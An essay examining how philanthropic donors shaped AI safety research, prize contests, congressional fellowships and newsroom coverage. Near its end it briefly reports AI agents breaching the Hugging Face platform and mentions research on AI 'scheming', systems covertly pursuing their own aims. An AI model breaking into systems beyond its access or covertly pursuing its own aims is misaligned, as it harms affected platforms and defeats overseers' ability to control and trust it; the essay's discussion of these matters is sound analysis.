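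David Thorstad, a philosopher, asked for a broader judging panel. He argued that self-selected groups that talk mostly online are especially prone to groupthink, and that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally appoint one or two of its own people and fill the other seats with outside experts. Jason Schukraft, one of the organisers, replied that he shared the concern about groupthink and hoped the contest would be "one small push" against it. He expected most entrants to share Open Philanthropy's basic worldview, and admitted that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different one because they were less familiar with how such people write and argue. He and his colleagues had considered outside judges but decided against them because the contest was meant to change Open Philanthropy's own thinking. He added that he was working on a separate project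 with people who disagreed about AI risk.

If the contest was an internal exercise, Schukraft is right, because an outside judge can't report what an Open Philanthropy employee found persuasive. But Thorstad is right that an internal panel can't tell anyone else whether the worldview survived a fair test. Schukraft's own admission about unfamiliar arguments is a better case for outside judges than most of what his critics wrote. An organisation that expects to miss certain kinds of good argument should probably include a judge who would recognise them.

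The results were less conformist than this might suggest. Schukraft reported 135 entries in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. One of the two top prizes went to economists who argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed an evolutionary argument for sudden loss of control over AI. Other winners argued that deceptive AI was less than 1% likely by default and that systems trained by imitation were probably safe. Open Philanthropy separately awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which it called the best recent challenge to its views. It had not funded the tournament, but had since recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

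The money did reach dissenters, but mostly those who gave better answers to the funder's question. Schukraft evidently knew that prizes also send signals, because he asked researchers not to "overanchor" on the winning essays when choosing topics. Prizes are also a cheap way to direct work. Open Philanthropy paid an average of $1,667 per entry, and 129 of the 135 entries earned nothing. Ahmed has remarked that the field depends on a lot of voluntary labour, and the unpaid entries are a clear example.

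### Congress and the newsroom

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to work on AI policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Congressional offices are short of staff and technical knowledge, so they welcome a free adviser. Even a completely honest adviser helps decide which experts the office calls and which memo the member reads first. The office still chooses the fellow and directs the work, as it does with the scientists and engineers whom learned societies have sent to Congress for decades.

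People sometimes attach a figure of $10 million a year for such fellowships to Ahmed's research, but it comes from Jacob Metcalf, her editor at First Monday, who mentioned it in the same podcast interview without giving a source. He asked how much "oxygen" that left for other views. Ahmed makes a related argument that legislators who spend time on speculative dangers put off problems that already have testable solutions. That risk is plausible, but attention to one problem doesn't always displace another. She complains that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took energy away from everyday regulation by treating large-scale computing like a weapon, yet the same order had a section on civil rights and discrimination.

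Justin Hendrix, who conducted the interview, told his guests that Senator Chuck Schumer had gone round the room at one of his AI forums asking people for their probability of doom. Entrants in the two contests were asked much the same thing. Schumer's question may be better evidence of influence than any count of fellows, because a senator had taken up the field's question in its preferred form.

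More recently, in her 2026 interview with UCLA DataX, Ahmed said that philanthropists pay to place fellows in major newsrooms and that some arrive with assumptions from AI safety. She said this raises the worry that they are "laundering that ideology through major media". She did not name any fellowships or articles.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism fits her description. It pays early-career reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms, including TIME and NBC News, and its funders have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The center says that its donors have no say in what fellows write and that the host newsrooms keep editorial control. That is a good answer to the charge that donors dictate stories, but Ahmed is worried about what reporters believe when they arrive. An editor can correct a false sentence more easily than notice that a reporter always calls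 the same few people. But reporters hired in the ordinary way have assumptions too, so to show that the funding made a difference, Ahmed would need to compare the fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat.

She also noted that about a fifth of the people on TIME's recent lists of the 100 most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Her co-author Klaudia Jaźwińska increasingly sees this as a distortion, because readers may mistake these people's views for expert consensus. Some readers surely do, but TIME was ranking influence, and Ahmed herself argues in her research that this small field has a lot of it.

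## Did funders change what researchers believed or said?

People who say that money shaped AI safety may mean that donors made the field bigger, changed the questions researchers ask, or made their answers less reliable. Ahmed plainly says that donors made the field bigger, and she comes close to saying that they changed its questions. She told Overthink that technology companies had shifted their staff to large language models, to the detriment of many other projects, and that money isn't going to the alternatives she would like to see. She is more careful about reliability. She reports that many researchers call the work pseudoscientific, but she has not named a finding that came out wrong because of a grant.

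Payrolls and grant lists are enough to show growth. To show that researchers changed their questions, one would look for people who took up a subject when a donor arrived or dropped it when the donor left. Reliability is the hardest to test, because that requires either comparing funded and unfunded people working on the same problem or proving that somebody held back a result.

### Public attention

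Ahmed's strongest causal claim is that AI safety "wouldn't have catapulted into public attention" without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. Nobody can observe what would have happened without that money, but the historical record allows a partial test.

The ideas are much older than the grants. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that more capable machines brought "the dominance of the machine" nearer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, and to a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom. Ahmed recommends *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's critical essay on effective altruism. It appeared in a literary magazine in 2015, when Open Philanthropy's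 technical safety grants totaled only $1.2 million.

For the next several years, the field had a lot of money but little public interest. Open Philanthropy's technical grants peaked in 2021, yet most people had still not heard of the field when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Money was clearly not enough to draw public attention, which fits Ahmed's remark in the same interview that ChatGPT's release was the main event.

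It is harder to say whether the funding was necessary. Geoffrey Hinton, whose warnings made headlines in May 2023, owed his fame to his work on neural networks, not to any foundation. But the one-sentence statement on extinction that he and many other scientists signed that month came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit funded by donations. Without the donors, ChatGPT would probably still have set off a wave of alarm, but with fewer prepared spokespeople and less talk of extinction. This claim is more modest than Ahmed's and better supported by the record.

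Getting attention also doesn't always mean getting one's way. Frazier (2024) noted in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that a bipartisan Senate group's AI plan made headlines for its focus on innovation, although it had a section on safeguarding against risks.

### After the Future Fund

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the community as "still going strong" after the Future Fund dissolved. Applications to the training programme MATS have since risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

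A sceptic could take this as proof that the ideas never depended on the money. Ahmed's defenders could reply that the money had already paid for training people and founding organisations, and that other donors remained to fund them. Growth in the whole field fits both accounts equally well.

The collapse was also a fairly small shock, since the Future Fund had put only about 15% of its early money into AI. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, calls the collapse incredibly damaging even though FTX's foundation provided a relatively small part of the funding for effective altruist causes. A better test would follow the individuals who held small grants, only some of whom found another funder. If those who found nobody kept doing the same research in their spare time, conviction mattered more than money. If they took jobs in other fields, the field needed the money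 more than its growth suggests. The Fund published enough grantees' names for someone to try this.

### Questions that lost their donor

A donor's influence on researchers is easier to see when it leaves than when it arrives, because the researchers and their opinions stay the same while the money changes. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, decided to stop funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. Its grants had supported much of the research at the think tank Rethink Priorities. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a Rethink Priorities staff member wrote that another donor had agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but that other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The staff member also thought the change had cost Rethink Priorities significant funding for research on digital sentience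 (whether AI systems could have experiences), but called this estimate speculative.

In that account, the donor's preferences changed, with no sign that anyone had learned anything new about shrimp. Each line of research then depended on whether a second donor wanted to fund it. This is good evidence that funders influence which questions people study, although most of the example is outside AI safety.

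The evidence within the field is mixed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which examines models' inner workings, "misguided". Transformer reports that he blamed it on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Anthropic's leaders may well have had that effect, but the grantmakers are a less likely cause, because in the July 2026 count of papers and grants, interpretability grew enormously on very little traceable grant money. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a lighter explanation for why academics joined in: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

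### Cremer and Kemp

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, then at existential risk institutes in Oxford and Cambridge, gave the most direct testimony that money discouraged people from speaking. In December 2021 they published a paper arguing that existential risk research lacked a rigorous and safe method and relied too heavily on one approach, which they called techno-utopian. It was their 28th version, and more than 20 people had reviewed it. Cremer wrote that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over the work.

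She said that some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared offending funders who favoured the approach. These scholars told the pair privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the pair in private, and some said they agreed with the arguments but did not want their names attached.

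William MacAskill replied that it pained him to hear this, and offered to fund thorough criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another commenter, who was about to start a job at Open Philanthropy, argued that the senior scholars were wrong. Cremer's institute at Oxford had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of grants, and it seemed inconceivable to the commenter that Open Philanthropy would stop funding it over one paper. Kemp's institute at Cambridge did not appear in the grants database, so it had no such funding to lose. The commenter had worked among the movement's leaders for three years and had looked for a case of retaliation and found none.

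Cremer largely agreed. Her dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff had suggested that they would not retaliate, and the scholars had given her no convincing reason for their fear. But those scholars influenced younger researchers' jobs and funding, and they acted as though the donor would punish criticism. Researchers can therefore become afraid to criticize a tolerant donor if the people between them and the donor don't know that it is tolerant.

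Cremer protected the reviewers' privacy, so nobody else can check what they said or whether some of them just thought the paper was weak. The paper was also published. Her account is good evidence that people were afraid, but much weaker evidence that fear changed the field's conclusions. Stronger evidence is hard to find because researchers who give in to this kind of fear publish nothing that anyone could count.

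### What grantees think the funder wants

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, tried to correct such beliefs in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that Open Philanthropy declines the vast majority of the opportunities it sees, often because another funder would suit them better or because the team has other priorities that quarter. He said most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong, and that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk.

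Muehlhauser also confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He thought this made little practical difference, because other donors had millions of dollars for such work and his team could find few promising groups to give the money to.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was not reassured. He accepted that Open Philanthropy works with its critics, but his best guess was that this was "much less true" of Good Ventures, which supplied the money. Someone who publicly criticised Good Ventures or Moskovitz might therefore lose a grant that Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to make. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influences. Muehlhauser disputed that figure, and Habryka offered to bet on it.

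Muehlhauser later posted examples of grantees criticising AI companies, but these do not answer Habryka, because the AI companies are not the donor. A better answer is Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Habryka announced in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, lists Moskovitz among the programme's initial funders. So at least one persistent public critic has kept access to the donor he criticised. However, Habryka is unusually prominent, and a first-year researcher might not expect the same treatment.

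Applicants also learn little from a refusal. When Open Philanthropy rejected the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, it praised the group's thinking on policy and doubted its political skill, but gave no scores or benchmarks. In a more recent comment, Muehlhauser explained that even a grantee that performs well may be underfunded because his team has no time to investigate it, or because it wants to diversify and other money is scarcer. An organisation can't easily tell these ordinary administrative reasons from disapproval.

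Lewars, who advises large donors, says he has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" In his view, one programme officer's uncertain judgment can decide whether a grantee survives. He declares a conflict of interest, since he runs an advisory firm and a fund that would gain if donors spread their money around. His fund is for global health, so the meetings may not have concerned AI, though most people who have worked at a charity with one big donor will recognise the question.

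He proposes a second funder of the same size, though he admits that this has drawbacks. New foundations might hire from the same small circle and reproduce its opinions. When more funders act alone, a harmful project is also more likely to find one enthusiastic enough to pay for it. He answers that a few large funders who consult each other would run less of that risk than a hundred small ones, and that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

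### Disclosure and the tobacco comparison

When Ahmed first presented the research at Princeton, Molly Crockett, a scholar there, pointed out that the tobacco industry has to make disclosures when it funds research, and asked whether the AI safety community had a similar culture. Ahmed told Hendrix that the community had the "hard opposite". She and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another to leave out or play down connections to effective altruism. She wants more disclosure so that people can see which voices are crowding out others.

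Ahmed's complaint about the forum users is fair, because a legislator who hears the same message from a think tank, a pollster and a fellow should be able to find out that all three come from one movement. But she did not say how many such posts there were or whether other users objected.

On money, "hard opposite" is too strong. The Future Fund published its grants, and her own study started from them. Coefficient Giving has a public database, from which the *AI safety funder bulletin* counted 226 AI safety grants in 2025. Coefficient also makes grants that it doesn't publish, and the bulletin gives no total for those. The database helps only people who think to look, so a newspaper reader needs the disclosure in the article itself. Transformer's essay on the field's insularity, for example, states that Coefficient is the outlet's primary funder.

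The comparison with tobacco suits AI companies better than foundations. Cigarette makers had internal research linking smoking to lung cancer, and their profits depended on public doubt. Moskovitz doesn't get richer when people fear AI, and if much of his wealth is tied to the industry, he could lose from the restrictions that some of his grantees want. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for discussing its downsides. Another former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Cremer described nervous colleagues, but nothing as systematic as this.

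Navaie proposes that alignment researchers share their research materials and document their attempts to disprove their own claims. This would help regardless of who funded the research, because outsiders could check the results instead of arguing about the donor.

### Who paid, and whether it is true

Learning that a donor paid for a warning can make it worthless as evidence, but doesn't show that it's false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous, and that an independent expert would warn of danger with 80% probability if it were and 20% if it weren't. Hearing the warning should raise their estimate to about 31%. If they then learn that the expert would have given the warning regardless, because a donor paid only for warnings, they should return to 10%. They have no reason to go lower, since the grant doesn't make the technology any safer.

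An appeal for funds deserves suspicion, but its claims still have to be checked, and Ahmed has good examples to support both points. She told Overthink that John McCarthy came up with the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and she draws on a history of data that treats AI as a hype term from the start. Yet the field went on to build things that work. She also told UCLA DataX that in the 1980s people in the American military and at Stanford portrayed a Japanese AI programme as a plan to take over the world with military AI, when it was intended to support a shrinking workforce and care for the elderly. There was little evidence for this portrayal, but it helped raise money for the Pentagon's research agency.

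Donors may also be selecting people who already agree with them, which would produce a one-sided field without changing anyone's views. A 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims, compared today's researchers with those who, 50 years ago, overestimated apes' language skills. Transformer quotes the paper's warning that people who are sincerely worried about AI may read too much into rogue behaviour, especially in a tight-knit community. That bias would remain even if the government funded all the research.

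Ahmed wants to ask the field's leading figures what everyone stands to lose if they are wrong, and says "they never have to talk about that". "Never" is too strong, because two of the field's own funders offered prizes for arguments against their views. In 2024, she also wondered what people who expected disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when that time ran out, between 2027 and 2029.

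### Were the priorities well chosen?

Some of the behaviour that donors paid people to prepare for has now happened. Stan reported in 2026 that OpenAI had called in Redwood Research after OpenAI's agents breached the platform Hugging Face.

The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy both funded Redwood in 2022. Donors had kept Redwood going, so it was available when a company needed outside help with its agents. The donors chose well on that subject. Ahmed relays the criticism that people who fear AI assume it can do things it can't. The breach also weakens that criticism, because these agents did break in.

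But the breach came nowhere near causing extinction, and an engineer could have warned against giving an unreliable program that much access without knowing about longtermism. Critics of AI safety also made predictions that came true, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors. To show that the donors' priorities were the best available, someone would have to compare what the money bought with what it could have bought elsewhere.

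Research on people is one candidate. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that past grants mainly went to technical alignment, and points out that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Its examples of narrow grant programmes come from OpenAI and the British government, so philanthropists aren't the only funders who do this, though they may find it easiest to change. The *AI safety funder bulletin* projects that Coefficient will give about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and ten such studies would cost less than 1% of that.
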